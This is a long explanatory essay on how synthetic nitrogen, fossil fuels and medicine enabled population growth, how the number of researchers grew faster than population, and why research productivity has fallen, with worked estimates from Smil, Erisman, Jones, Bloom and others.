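*Detonator of the population explosion* (Smil, 1999) describes how quickly the process went from the laboratory to the factory. Fritz Haber, a German professor, demonstrated it to BASF chemists on 2 July 1909. The head of BASF's laboratories was horrified by the pressure of 100 atmospheres, since a vessel under only seven had exploded the day before. But Carl Bosch, who led BASF's nitrogen research, thought steelmakers could supply strong enough equipment. Commercial production began in September 1913. Most of the effect on food came much later, because farmers began using synthetic nitrogen on a large scale only after 1950.

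Most estimates of the share of the world's population fed by this nitrogen fall between 40% and 50%. Nobody can observe the share directly, so researchers calculate it in several ways.

One way to estimate how much people depend on synthetic fertiliser is to trace the nitrogen in their food. Smil estimates that synthetic fertiliser supplied 44–51% of the nitrogen that crops received in the mid-1990s, and that about 85% of the nitrogen in people's food came from crops, either directly or through animals that ate them. Multiplying these shares implies that about 40% of the nitrogen in people's food came from synthetic fertiliser.

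Another method estimates how many people today's cropland could feed at the average yields of 1900. The result is about 2.9 billion, or 3.2 billion including food from grazing and fishing. If everyone also ate as people did in the late 1990s, the number would fall to 2.4 billion. This calculation removes every improvement in yields since 1900, including better seeds, irrigation and machinery, so it overstates the effect of nitrogen alone.

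In *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, Erisman and colleagues (2008) tried to allow for those other improvements. They assumed that without more nitrogen, productivity would still have risen by 20% between 1950 and 2000.

| Calculation | Date | Share of people depending on it |
|---|---|---|
| Smil: nitrogen in food | 1990s | 40% |
| Smil: yields of 1900, mostly vegetarian diet | about 2000 | 47% |
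| Smil: yields of 1900, modern diet | about 2000 | 60% |
| Erisman and colleagues: 20% gain without more nitrogen | 2000 | 44% |
| Erisman and colleagues: the same method | 2008 | 48% |

The result depends heavily on the assumption that other improvements would have raised productivity by 20%. Erisman and colleagues estimate that the number of people per hectare of arable land rose from 1.9 in 1908 to 4.3 in 2008. Raising 1.9 by 20% gives 2.3, which would leave about 47% of today's people unfed. The same rough calculation gives 34% if other improvements had raised productivity by 50%, and 56% if there had been no other improvements.

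The estimates are also less independent than their agreement suggests. Our World in Data's *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026), a widely used data series, takes its figures up to 2008 from the graph in Erisman's paper and holds the share at 48% for every later year. That share of the current population is about 4 billion people.

Many of those 4 billion would not starve if fertiliser use fell. Rich countries used about 35% of the world's nitrogen fertiliser when Smil wrote, and he calculated that they could cut their use by half or even two-thirds and still eat adequately, though they would eat less meat and export less. Much of the fertiliser is also wasted, because harvested crops take up only about 35% of the synthetic nitrogen that farmers apply, according to the review *Self-fertilizing crops*. Smil judged that synthetic nitrogen makes the difference between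 malnutrition and an adequate diet for at least a third of humanity.

Older methods could not have filled the gap. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) notes that legumes in nineteenth-century western Europe yielded less than half as much as cereals, and that manure only returns nitrogen that the crops already contained. Manure is plentiful today partly because synthetic fertiliser grows the animals' feed. But without Haber and Bosch, somebody else would probably have found a way to make ammonia for fertiliser some years or decades later. Other industrial methods of fixing nitrogen already existed, and their main drawback was cost.

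### Coal, oil and land

Before people burned coal in large amounts, land had to supply fuel and transport as well as food. A field could grow grain for people, oats for horses or trees for firewood, but not all three at once. E. A. Wrigley, a historian of the English population, argued that the shortage of land limited every economy before the Industrial Revolution, however inventive its people were.

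Wrigley's calculation starts from the fact that an acre of well-managed woodland yields enough wood each year to give roughly as much heat as a ton of coal. To replace its coal with firewood, England would have needed about 11 million acres of woodland in 1800, more than a third of the country. By 1850 it would have needed about 48 million acres, one and a half times the country's area. Without coal, England would have made less iron, fired fewer bricks and run fewer engines rather than plant forests on that scale. The acreage therefore shows how far coal took the economy beyond what its land could support, but it cannot be converted directly into a number of people.

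In the 1910s, American farmers used about a quarter of their cropland to grow feed for horses and mules. Oil-powered tractors and lorries later replaced these animals, which freed most of that land to grow food.

Making ammonia for fertiliser requires hydrogen, which factories get mostly from natural gas or, in China, from coal (World Economic Forum, 2023). Ammonia production accounts for about 1% of the world's energy use, according to the review *Wheat in 2025*. An article in Rural 21 reports that 1.07 billion people a year eat food that depends on imported fertiliser, and another 710 million eat food that depends on fertiliser made with imported gas.

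The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, credits fossil fuels with 60% of humanity's food and clothing, and argues that farmers would need 150% more cropland without them. The second figure follows from the first, because if existing land produced only 40% as much, the world would need 2.5 times as much land to maintain production. This assumes that nothing could replace fossil fuels and that the additional land would be as good as the existing fields. The first assumption is already doubtful for fertiliser, because electricity can produce the hydrogen it requires by splitting water. Carnegie Science's *Green fertilizers could revolutionize agriculture and increase food security* reports on a study led by Lorenzo Rosa and Davide Tonelli, which found that small production plants running on renewable energy could supply most nitrogen fertiliser by the end of the decade. Fossil fuels were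 essential to past population growth, but the present population may not always need them.

### What population would have been without these advances

If earlier discoveries allowed the number of potential researchers to grow, it matters where those discoveries came from and whether similar ones can follow.

| Advance | Who made it | Room for further gains |
|---|---|---|
| Potato and maize in the Old World | American farmers, then sailors and traders | Little: the crops have already spread |
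| Coal | Miners and engine builders | Little: people use up a fixed stock |
| Smallpox vaccine | A country doctor | None for smallpox; other vaccines followed |
| Sewers and clean water | Engineers and city governments | Only where people still lack them |
| Synthetic nitrogen | A university laboratory and a company | Some, mainly from wasting less |
| Short-stemmed wheat and rice | Research institutes | Some: breeding continues |
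| Antibiotics | Universities, companies and governments | Some, but bacteria become resistant |

Organised research contributed little to the first doubling of population after 1800. Most of that growth came from new land, coal, American crops, a vaccine and better sanitation. Of these, only sanitation owed much to professional scientists, and only after they had shown in the late nineteenth century that germs cause disease. The later doublings depended much more on laboratories and research institutes. The claim that research made its own expansion possible therefore fits the twentieth century much better than the nineteenth.

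Many of the gains cannot happen twice. The share of children who survive to the age of five has risen from less than 60% to more than 96%. Even if every child survived to that age, the next generation would be only about 4% larger. Higher survival multiplied the population for several generations because families stayed large. Now that families are small, further medical progress will mostly increase the number of old people.

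Without modern medicine, farming and fossil fuels, the population might have grown at only the 0.1% a year that Newberry considers typical of farming societies. The 985 million people of 1800 would then have become about 1.2 billion by now. But growth had already reached about 0.5% a year during the eighteenth century, before vaccination or synthetic fertiliser and when coal was important in few places outside Britain. At that rate, there would now be about 3 billion people.

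Smil's calculation from crop yields gives a similar upper range of 2.4 to 3.2 billion, but it includes all the cropland that farmers have cleared since 1900, much of it with the help of tractors and railways. A population of that size, instead of today's 8.3 billion, would mean losing 1.4 to 1.8 of the three doublings. If the same share of people did research, the world would have 30–40% as many researchers as it does now. It would probably have even fewer, because more people would have to farm.

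These figures show how many people the old methods could have supported, but not how many people each discovery added, since families also choose how many children to have. The Green Revolution fed hundreds of millions of people, yet the world's population ended up smaller than it would have been without it. By the 1960s, new farming technology was increasing the supply of researchers more by allowing more people to leave the land and stay at school than by adding to the population.

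### Whether each rescue must come sooner than the last

According to the physicist Geoffrey West, of the Santa Fe Institute, a growing population repeatedly approaches the limits of its resources and escapes by making a major innovation, such as the use of fossil fuels or the Green Revolution. Each escape allows more growth, which brings the next limit closer. In Scientific American's *Why Innovation Won't Defuse the Population Bomb*, West argues that continuous growth therefore needs major innovations at shorter and shorter intervals, until people would need something like an industrial revolution every year. He considers that obviously unsustainable.

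The argument comes from his work on cities. In 2007 West and his colleagues reported that wages, patents and other products of social life grow faster than a city's population, roughly in proportion to

population^1.15

Because the exponent is above 1, a city that turns this output into further growth would become infinitely large at a finite date, for the same reason as in Kremer's model. Resources run out before that happens, so growth collapses unless an innovation restarts the process. The time available before each collapse is proportional to

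population^(−0.15)

In this formula, the interval between major innovations shortens as population grows, but only slowly. If the model's other quantities stay fixed, each doubling of population shortens the interval by about 10%, so three doublings would cut a century to 73 years, a 27% reduction. Cutting a century to one year would require the population to grow to about 20 trillion times its size. Innovations may also change the model's other quantities and shorten the interval further, but the conclusion then depends on how much those quantities change, which cannot be calculated from the formula for cities.

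West's premise of unlimited growth no longer describes population, whose growth rate has been falling since the 1960s. His argument applies better to total consumption, which can keep rising when population does not. He also treats innovation as a series of separate rescues, while the advances in farming overlapped and improved gradually. Haber's discovery took half a century to reach most farms. Between 1980 and 2000, American farmers raised their maize harvest per kilogram of nitrogen fertiliser from 42 kg to 57 kg without a revolution in farming. A larger population also has more people looking for the next innovation. Whether they can find it quickly enough depends on how much harder research becomes, which West's model does not measure.

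### Population growth and resource limits

In *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*, Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026) argue that the human population has already reached the limits. Carrying capacity is the number of individuals that an environment can support indefinitely. Ecologists often estimate it for animals by plotting a population's growth rate against its size and finding the size at which growth would stop. Bradshaw and colleagues did this for humans, using annual data from 1800 to 2023.

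From 1800 to 1949, the growth rate rose with population, by 0.33 to 0.46 percentage points for each additional billion people. This is the pattern Kremer found, but with a slightly lower slope. After an unsettled period in the 1950s, the relationship reversed. Since 1962, the growth rate has fallen by about 0.24 points for each additional billion, and a straight line accounts for 95% of the variation. Extending the line to zero growth gives a maximum population of 11.7 to 12.4 billion.

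The study dates this maximum to between 2067 and 2076, but the fitted line does not imply those dates. When growth falls in proportion to the room left below the ceiling, a population approaches the ceiling ever more slowly and never reaches it. Starting from 8.1 billion in 2023, the line gives about 10.6 billion people in 2070.

The study's most widely reported result, a "sustainable" population of about 2.5 billion, has a weaker basis. Bradshaw and colleagues define this as the population when pre-1950 growth was fastest. They date that peak to 1929–30, when the world's population was nearer 2 billion by most estimates. In any case, the fastest growth before 1950 is weak evidence of how many people the planet can support.

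Bradshaw and colleagues also reach a similar number from ecological footprints, which compare what people consume with what ecosystems can regenerate. By this measure, humanity uses 1.7 Earths. They set the target at half an Earth, which allows 2.35 billion people at present consumption. A target of one Earth would allow 4.7 billion. Population Matters, a British charity that campaigns for a smaller population, supported the project, and one co-author works for the Global Footprint Network, which promotes the footprint measure.

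The ecologist Phillip Haubrock objected in a published comment that the demographic transition explains the slowdown even without a shortage of resources. He also noted that two quantities with strong trends can appear related when neither affects the other. Population has risen every year since 1962, so anything that fell steadily over the same decades would fit a line when plotted against it.

In *Reply to comment on 'Global human population has surpassed Earth's sustainable carrying capacity'*, Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026) argue that the demographic transition is only a description and that income does not explain it well. The Indian state of Kerala had about 1.8 children per woman in 1991 despite modest incomes, while Saudi Arabia averaged almost 5.8 between 1980 and 2000 despite high incomes. They accept that any estimate of a sustainable population involves value judgements.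 They also say that limits can act through institutions, the cost of raising children or people's perceptions, without famine or more deaths.

That definition is so broad that it could include almost any reason for having fewer children. Bradshaw and colleagues themselves attribute the fall in Kerala's birth rate to schooling, health services and more power for women, none of which suggests that resources were running out. Environmental damage may well require changes in how people use land and energy, but a smaller population would not guarantee those changes. Kuruc (2026), in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*, argues that shrinking, ageing societies may lack the money and the political will for effective climate policy.

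The study's other data are also better explained by people choosing smaller families than by scarcity. Life expectancy rose throughout the decades in which population growth slowed. Growth slowed first in Europe, North America, Latin America and East Asia, whereas scarcity should have slowed it first in the poorest places. In sub-Saharan Africa, the relationship turned negative only in 2010.

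## How researchers multiplied faster than the population

The number of researchers is the population multiplied by the share of people who do research. Both have grown over the past century, but the share has grown far more, so it accounts for most of the increase in researchers.

The two contributions are easiest to compare in doublings, because doublings can be added. If the population doubles and the share of researchers quadruples, the number of researchers grows eightfold, which is three doublings, one from population and two from the share.

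### The United States since 1930

American research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, according to Bloom and colleagues. The country's population rose about 2.5-fold, from 123 million in 1930 to 309 million in 2010. Dividing one by the other leaves a ninefold rise from other sources:

23 / 2.5 ≈ 9

Research effort doubled 4.5 times. Population growth accounts for 1.3 of those doublings, or a little under 30%, and everything else accounts for the other 3.2.

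Effort here is spending divided by wages, not a headcount, so the ninefold rise does not mean that the share of Americans working in laboratories is nine times as large. The spending figure comes from the national accounts and is mainly research and development (R&D), but it also includes the cost of creating software, books, films and music.

An actual headcount shows a similar pattern for part of the period. Jones reported in 1995 that the number of American scientists and engineers doing R&D had grown from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987. That is roughly a fivefold increase, or about 4.4% a year. The US population grew 1.6-fold over the same years, so the share of Americans doing research about tripled.

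### The world's researchers

The number of researchers per million people worldwide rose from 1,141 in 2015 to 1,486 in 2023, according to UNESCO's latest figures in *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (UN Statistics Division, 2026). Multiplying these rates by world population gives about 8.5 million full-time researchers in 2015 and 12 million in 2023. The total grew by 4.4% a year, fast enough to double in 16 years. Population growth accounted for about one percentage point of this, and the rising share of people working as researchers accounted for the other 3.4.

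| Region | Researchers per million people, 2015 | Researchers per million people, 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand | 4,952 | 4,864 | −2% |
| Europe and Northern America | 3,540 | 4,358 | +23% |
| Eastern and South-Eastern Asia | 1,393 | 2,100 | +51% |
| Northern Africa and Western Asia | 788 | 1,200 | +52% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 546 | 668 | +22% |
| Central and Southern Asia | 234 | 353 | +51% |
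| World | 1,141 | 1,486 | +30% |

Sub-Saharan Africa has only 88 researchers per million people. Countries within a region also differ widely. In 2022 Denmark had 8,736 per million, Germany 5,787 and Italy 2,796, according to Destatis, the German statistics office.

China has about a quarter of the world's researchers, but its official statistics count R&D workers, which can make its share look much larger. Dividing total R&D spending by spending per full-time worker, both from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on National Expenditures on Science and Technology in 2024*, implies 7.2 million R&D workers in 2023 and 7.6 million in 2024. The number had reached 7.95 million by 2025, up from 5.24 million in 2020, according to *China's Capacity for Sci-tech Innovation Greatly Enhanced* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026).

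These totals include technicians and support staff. Researchers make up 42% of China's R&D workers, compared with an average of 68% in the OECD and the European Union (OECD, 2026). China's 7.2 million R&D workers in 2023 therefore included about 3 million researchers. Comparing all 7.2 million with the world's 12 million researchers would overstate China's share, putting it at 60%.

Even the narrower word "researcher" covers many people who would not call themselves scientists. The OECD includes engineers and managers who design and oversee R&D projects. According to Our World in Data, the international definition also includes researchers in the humanities, and master's and doctoral students who do research.

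Revisions to the data can also look like growth. An earlier UNESCO report counted 8.8 million researchers in 2018, up 13.7% in four years, according to *Number of scientists worldwide reaches 8.8M* (2021), from the news service Science|Business. The newer figures imply about 9.7 million for that year. Comparing the old count for 2018 with the new one for 2023 would give growth of 6.4% a year instead of 4.4%.

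### What raised the share

Long schooling had to become common before research could become a common job. Jones notes that the average American had about 4 years of schooling in 1900 and 13 by the end of the century. Universities have since expanded almost everywhere. The world had about 100 million students in higher education in 2000 and 269 million in 2024, according to Ethical Marketing News' *Number of students in higher education more than doubled in 20 years*. Enrollment grew 4.2% a year, nearly the same rate as the number of researchers. About 80% of young people in Western Europe and Northern America are enrolled, compared with 9% in sub-Saharan Africa.

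More students also go abroad to universities that can train them. Their number rose from 2.1 million in 2000 to nearly 7.3 million in 2023, according to The PIE News' *Global HE enrolment reaches 269 million as student mobility triples* (2026).

Graduates become researchers only if somebody pays them to do research. In the late nineteenth century, German chemical companies began to hire scientists in large numbers, and governments became major funders during the Second World War and the Cold War. In 1964 the US federal government paid for about two-thirds of American R&D. Companies have since taken the lead, accounting for 73% of R&D spending in the OECD area in 2024, up from 67% in 2010, according to the OECD (2026). Government research budgets in the area fell 4.1% that year after inflation.

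Spending figures give a much lower growth rate for research effort than the headcount does. Worldwide, R&D spending rose from 1.71% of GDP in 2015 to 1.92% in 2023, according to the UN Statistics Division. After inflation, spending grew by 4.9% a year. About 1.5 points of that came from R&D's rising share of GDP and 1 point from population growth, which leaves about 2.4 points for growth in GDP per person. If researchers' wages rose as fast as GDP per person, spending divided by wages grew by only 2.5% a year. At that rate research effort doubles every 28 years, compared with 16 years for the number of researchers.

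One likely reason for the gap is that hiring grew fastest in countries where researchers earn less. A headcount gives equal weight to researchers in Boston and Hanoi, while a measure based on spending gives more weight to those with higher salaries and better-equipped laboratories. Neither measure is obviously right, since pay reflects local living standards as well as skill. But anyone who uses the steady-growth formula g = λn/β has to use the same measure of research effort for both n and β.

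The number of researchers also grew because women entered research. In 2023 women made up 31.4% of the world's researchers by headcount, with regional shares ranging from 23.8% in Eastern Asia to 46.8% in Central Asia. If research was once almost entirely male, women have added 46% to the number of men, or slightly more than half a doubling. That is an upper limit on their contribution to growth, because some women filled posts that would otherwise have gone to men.

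Recently, the largest share of the growth has come from countries that used to do little research. Eastern and South-Eastern Asia accounted for about half of the world's additional researchers between 2015 and 2023, and Europe and Northern America for less than 30%. Each region now has about 41% of the total. China already awards more doctorates in science and engineering than the United States. It awarded 53,000 in 2022, while the United States awarded 45,000 in 2023, according to NCSES's *Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* (2026), an American government report.

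### Price's forecast of saturation

Around 1960 Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, noticed that the number of scientists and the number of publications had both been doubling every 10 to 15 years. Doubling every 15 years for three centuries makes 20 doublings, or a millionfold increase. World population went through only about two and a half doublings between 1650 and 1960.

Price saw that this could not last, because scientists would eventually outnumber people. He expected science to follow a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off as it approaches a ceiling. According to Gastfriend in *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, Price also thought the levelling-off had already begun. In 1994 the physicist David Goodstein argued that events had proved Price right.

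The American figures support Price's prediction that a single country's research workforce would stop growing exponentially. The number of PhDs that US universities awarded each year grew exponentially until 1971 and then began to level off. But Gastfriend added figures for Britain, Australia, India and China, and found that the combined number had kept growing exponentially since 1961, though it took about 18 years to double instead of 15. In the 1980s, China began to make up for the American slowdown. Gastfriend's data are thin, since he left out Germany, France and Japan and had to extend most of the other countries' figures backwards from 1999 along a straight line. Still, the UNESCO counts give a similar doubling time. Price did not allow for how many other countries had yet to build a research workforce.

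Publications showed no sign of levelling off either. Bornmann and Mutz (2014), in *Growth rates of modern science*, identified three phases of growth, with the rate roughly tripling from one phase to the next. Output grew by less than 1% a year until the middle of the eighteenth century, by 2–3% until the period between the world wars, and by 8–9% from then until 2012. At 8–9% a year, output doubles in eight or nine years.

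That estimate is probably too high. Bornmann and Mutz reached back to the 1600s by counting the works that later papers cited, so they missed any publication that nobody cites any more. Old publications are more likely to have been forgotten, which makes early output look too small and growth too fast. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) instead used the cumulative number of publications in four databases. They found that growth varied between periods but has averaged 4.1% a year since the beginnings of modern science, which means a doubling time of about 17 years.

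Gastfriend argues that only an enormous decline in standards could cancel out so many doublings in the number of papers. This replies to the common objection that more papers do not mean more science because standards have fallen. At one doubling every 15 years, the number of papers doubled almost seven times in the twentieth century. If the share of findings that other scientists can reproduce had halved over the same period, the amount of sound research would still have doubled almost six times.

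### Whether most scientists who ever lived are alive now

Price estimated that 80–90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive at the time, and people still repeat the claim. It follows from the doubling time. Suppose the number of people who become scientists each year doubles every T years, and each of them lives for another L years. Everyone who qualified more than L years ago is dead, so

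share still alive = 1 − 2^(−L/T)

Gastfriend assumes that scientists finish their PhDs at 27 and die at 80, so L is 53 years. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years, 91% of all scientists who have ever lived are alive today. The share is 87% if doubling takes 18 years and 97% if it takes 10. Gastfriend also counted PhDs awarded since 1900 and got 90%. He left out scientists who qualified before then, but they were too few to change the result much.

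So the claim is about right, at least if a scientist is someone with a PhD. But the share is the same in every generation as long as the number of scientists keeps doubling at the same pace and they live equally long, so it isn't special to the present. By comparison, only about 7% of all the people ever born are alive today, because the human population has grown much more slowly over its history.

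### More papers without more researchers

Paper counts used to be a rough guide to the number of researchers, because each person could write only so many papers. AI tools have weakened that link. The clearest evidence comes from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journals review them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports how many submissions the site receives each month.

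| Month | Submissions | Growth per year since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

Submissions took almost eight years to double, then two years to double again. If the number of researchers kept growing by 4.4% a year, it rose by only 9% between 2024 and 2026. Some of the extra papers may come from people new to the site, but Boboris reports that open repositories in general are receiving many more submissions per author.

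Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited everyone to two submissions a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while the site works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Volunteers check the submissions, and Gault (2026) reports that a fairly small group of authors was taking up a disproportionate amount of the volunteers' time with low-quality papers. The site also complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who split one study into several papers.

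The limit did not reduce total submissions, which reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October is a day longer than September, and the daily average rose by only about 1%.

Some of the additional papers may contain real results. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the limit, argues that researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can now get from a question to an answer in days instead of months. She says the amount of science that enters the record now depends on how much time human moderators have. If she is right, output per researcher has risen, though the moderators consider much of the increase padding. In either case, a doubling of papers no longer implies anything like a doubling of researchers.

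### Jones's growth accounting

If most of the growth in research came from a rising share, then much of recent economic growth came from a source that must eventually run out. Jones estimates how much. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since the 1950s, and he divides this growth among its sources:

growth of income per person = schooling + employment + allocation + γ × (growth of research share + growth of labour force)

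2.0% = 0.5% + 0.2% + 0.3% + ⅓ × (2% + 1%)

The exponent γ (gamma) corresponds to λ/β in the steady-growth formula. When γ is one-third, each doubling of the number of researchers eventually raises income by about 26%.

Schooling contributes 0.5 points because Americans gained almost a year of it each decade, and a year of schooling raises a worker's output by roughly 5–7%. Employment contributes 0.2 points because the share of Americans with jobs rose from about 55% to 62%, mainly as women took paid work. "Allocation" means how well the economy matches people and capital to their most productive uses. It improved partly because employers discriminated less against women and Black Americans. Capital relative to output hardly changed, so it adds nothing.

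| Source of growth | Percentage points per year | Why it can or cannot continue |
|---|---|---|
| Larger share of workers in research | 0.7 | The share cannot exceed 100% |
| More schooling | 0.5 | People cannot study all their lives |
| Better allocation | 0.3 | It stops once nobody is in the wrong job |
| Population growth | 0.3 | It continues only while the population grows |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 | The share cannot exceed 100% |

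Population growth therefore supplied less than a fifth of the growth in income, although in Jones's model it is the only source that can last. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) calls the other forces "inherently temporary". If they all stopped and the labour force kept growing by 1% a year, income per person would eventually grow by only 0.33% a year.

Jones describes the calculation as "back of the envelope", and two of its numbers are especially uncertain. He takes the 0.3 points for better allocation from one study of discrimination. Another study found that allocation in American manufacturing had worsened, though measurement error may explain most of that result. He also assumes the value of γ. The data show only that new ideas added about 1% a year, which is consistent with many combinations of γ and growth in the research share.

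Other plausible values of γ do not change the conclusion much. If research effort grew by 4.3% a year, as Bloom and colleagues estimate, γ would be about 0.23, and population growth would contribute 0.23 points instead of 0.33. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, did not account for allocation separately and got a γ of 0.38. Population growth would then contribute 0.38 points, still less than a fifth of the total.

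Growth stayed near 2% for so long only because its temporary sources kept being renewed. The boost from a single increase in the share of researchers fades fairly quickly. With β = 3, Jones calculates that if technology starts out growing at 2% a year and its long-run rate is 1%, half the gap closes in about 14 years. The share therefore had to keep rising to keep growth high. Schooling in the United States has already stopped rising. About 85% of young Americans finish high school and a third complete a four-year degree, and neither figure has risen much since the 1990s.

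## Why each doubling of research effort has bought less

American research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, while the growth rate of total factor productivity fell to a little more than half its 1930s level. If each unit of effort had kept adding the same percentage to technology, that growth rate would have risen 23-fold too. Dividing growth by effort, Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity fell 41-fold.

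"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress by the average growth of total factor productivity in each decade, which smooths out recessions. It measures research effort as research spending divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. By these measures, research productivity fell 5.1% a year, halving every 13 or 14 years. Effort doubled only every 16 years, slightly too slowly to compensate, so growth slowed.

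Research productivity fell unevenly, dropping 8-fold between the 1960s and the 2000s but only 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s, a rate of one halving about every 26 years. Research productivity rose slightly in the 1990s, when productivity growth temporarily recovered.

### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

Economists who assumed constant research productivity had an explanation for national figures like these. A growing economy makes more kinds of products, so the extra researchers may spread out over more product lines, leaving no more on each line than before. Research on any one product could then be as productive as ever. To test this, Bloom and colleagues looked at single products, diseases and companies.

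| Case | Period | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | 12-fold |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 7.3-fold | 5.8-fold |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 2.0-fold | 3.8-fold |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | None: it rose 1.7-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Cancer, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 4.8-fold |
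| Heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| Listed companies, by sales | Three decades | 3.8-fold | 9.2-fold |

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern called Moore's Law. Bloom and colleagues estimated how much research this took by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate how much of each conglomerate's research concerned chips. Research productivity fell between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on how the spending is divided up, though a preliminary draft of their paper put the fall at 75-fold. For Intel alone the fall is 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects its growth from a small company.

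The crop figures depend even more on what counts as relevant research. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. The table includes research on weedkillers and pesticides. With seed research alone, research effort on corn rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 52-fold. For cotton, research productivity fell almost 4-fold instead of rising as it does in the table. Yields also respond to weather and fertiliser. However, an essay published by the OECD notes that broader measures of American farm technology have slowed too, and that a changing climate and pests do not easily explain the slowdown.

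For medicine, Bloom and colleagues count absolute gains instead of percentages, because life expectancy tends to rise by a steady number of years per decade. The number of new drugs that American regulators approved each year showed little trend for most of the period. In 2014, one of the best years, they approved about 1.8 times as many as in 1970, but research effort had risen ninefold. Research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007, before recovering to a fifth of its 1970 level in 2014.

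For individual diseases, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the years of life saved by lower death rates and divides them by the number of published clinical trials. In 1985 each cancer trial corresponded to more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people, and in 2006 to just over one. But the figure had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research in a field can become easier before it becomes harder. And if research effort is measured by all publications on cancer instead of only trials, productivity fell by a factor of just 1.2 in 31 years.

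The company data are broader but less precise. Bloom and colleagues used growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker as a sign of new ideas and compared it with research spending. On average, research productivity fell by about 9% a year. But sales can change for many reasons unrelated to research, and successful young companies usually grow more slowly as they mature. Nintil, a blog on science and economics, mentions a 2020 study by Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund that applied the same method to firms in China and Germany and found similar declines.

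### From the measurements to β

If λ = 1, the idea production function makes research productivity equal to α · A^(−β). It then falls by β per cent whenever technology improves by 1%, so

β = yearly fall in research productivity / yearly growth of technology

For the American economy, this gives 5.1% / 1.5% = 3.4. The first worked example of steady growth uses 3.1, which comes from slightly different inputs. For chips, it gives 6.8% / 35%, or about 0.2.

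Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though β was far lower. Each percentage improvement in chips made the next one only slightly harder, but the industry made so many improvements that the difficulty added up. Firms kept expanding their research anyway because demand for better chips was so strong.

For the crops in the table, β ranges from −0.9 for cotton to 4.5 for corn, and for companies it is around 1 to 2. Fort and colleagues object that allowing a different β for every industry and period makes it possible to fit any data, so a good fit is not evidence that the stock of ideas causes the decline. The calculation also attributes the whole decline in research productivity to the advance of technology, so if part of the decline had another cause, the true β is lower.

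### Competing explanations

The proposed causes differ in what else they predict, and in what would happen if research effort stopped growing.

| Explanation | What else should happen | If effort stopped growing |
|---|---|---|
| People make the easy discoveries first | Old fields slow down while new ones advance quickly | Each further advance is still harder |
| Newcomers have more to learn | Researchers start later, specialise more and form larger teams | Each further advance is still harder |
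| Researchers duplicate each other's work | Productivity drops when effort surges | This part of the decline stops |
| Expansion brings in less able people | Average ability falls as the share of workers in research rises | This part stops once the share is stable |
| Institutions choose projects badly | Productivity varies with the way funders and firms choose | Better choices could reverse it |

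The long decline in research productivity for chips and crops is consistent with easy discoveries running out. New fields could make up for old ones running out, as electricity followed steam and semiconductors followed the combustion engine. They probably have not done so fully, because the national figures include gains from new fields and still show a steep fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the search for entirely new products could still be as productive as before if all the additional researchers went into improving existing ones. They consider this unlikely, since a growing research workforce would have little reason to avoid the more productive work.

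Benjamin Jones, a different economist from Charles Jones, argued in 2009 that as knowledge accumulates, newcomers must learn more before they can add to it. He found that inventors were getting their first patents at a later age, specialising more and working in larger teams. In a separate study, he estimated that Nobel laureates and great inventors began producing major ideas about eight years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning.

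Losing eight years from a 40-year career reduces a researcher's working time by a fifth. That is about a third of one halving, whereas American research productivity halved more than five times. If the burden of knowledge is a major cause, most of its effect must come from narrower expertise and the effort of coordinating teams. Fort and colleagues point out that Jones uses a model to connect these trends to slower growth, but does not link inventors' ages or team sizes to economic output in the data.

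Duplication explains a moderate part of the fall in research productivity. With λ = 0.75, a 23-fold rise in effort has the effect of a 10.5-fold rise. That accounts for a factor of 2.2 in the 41-fold decline and leaves a factor of 19 unexplained. Even with λ = 0.5, research productivity would have fallen more than 8-fold for other reasons.

Fort and colleagues cite recent work in which researchers and equipment complement each other, so extra researchers add less when laboratories and instruments do not keep up. That smaller gain can look like the result of duplicated work.

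### Whether expansion lowers the average researcher's ability

In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017. The share of workers in research tripled over roughly that time. If the people best suited to research were already doing it, newcomers would be less suited to it on average.

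Nobody tested researchers' ability in 1960, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings. They use a survey of American college graduates that asks whether people do research and development and follows some of them between jobs. People who left research had been earning less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers who only just chose research over other work are less able than the average researcher. Earnings among researchers also became more unequal after 1960, as the model predicts if expansion adds less able researchers.

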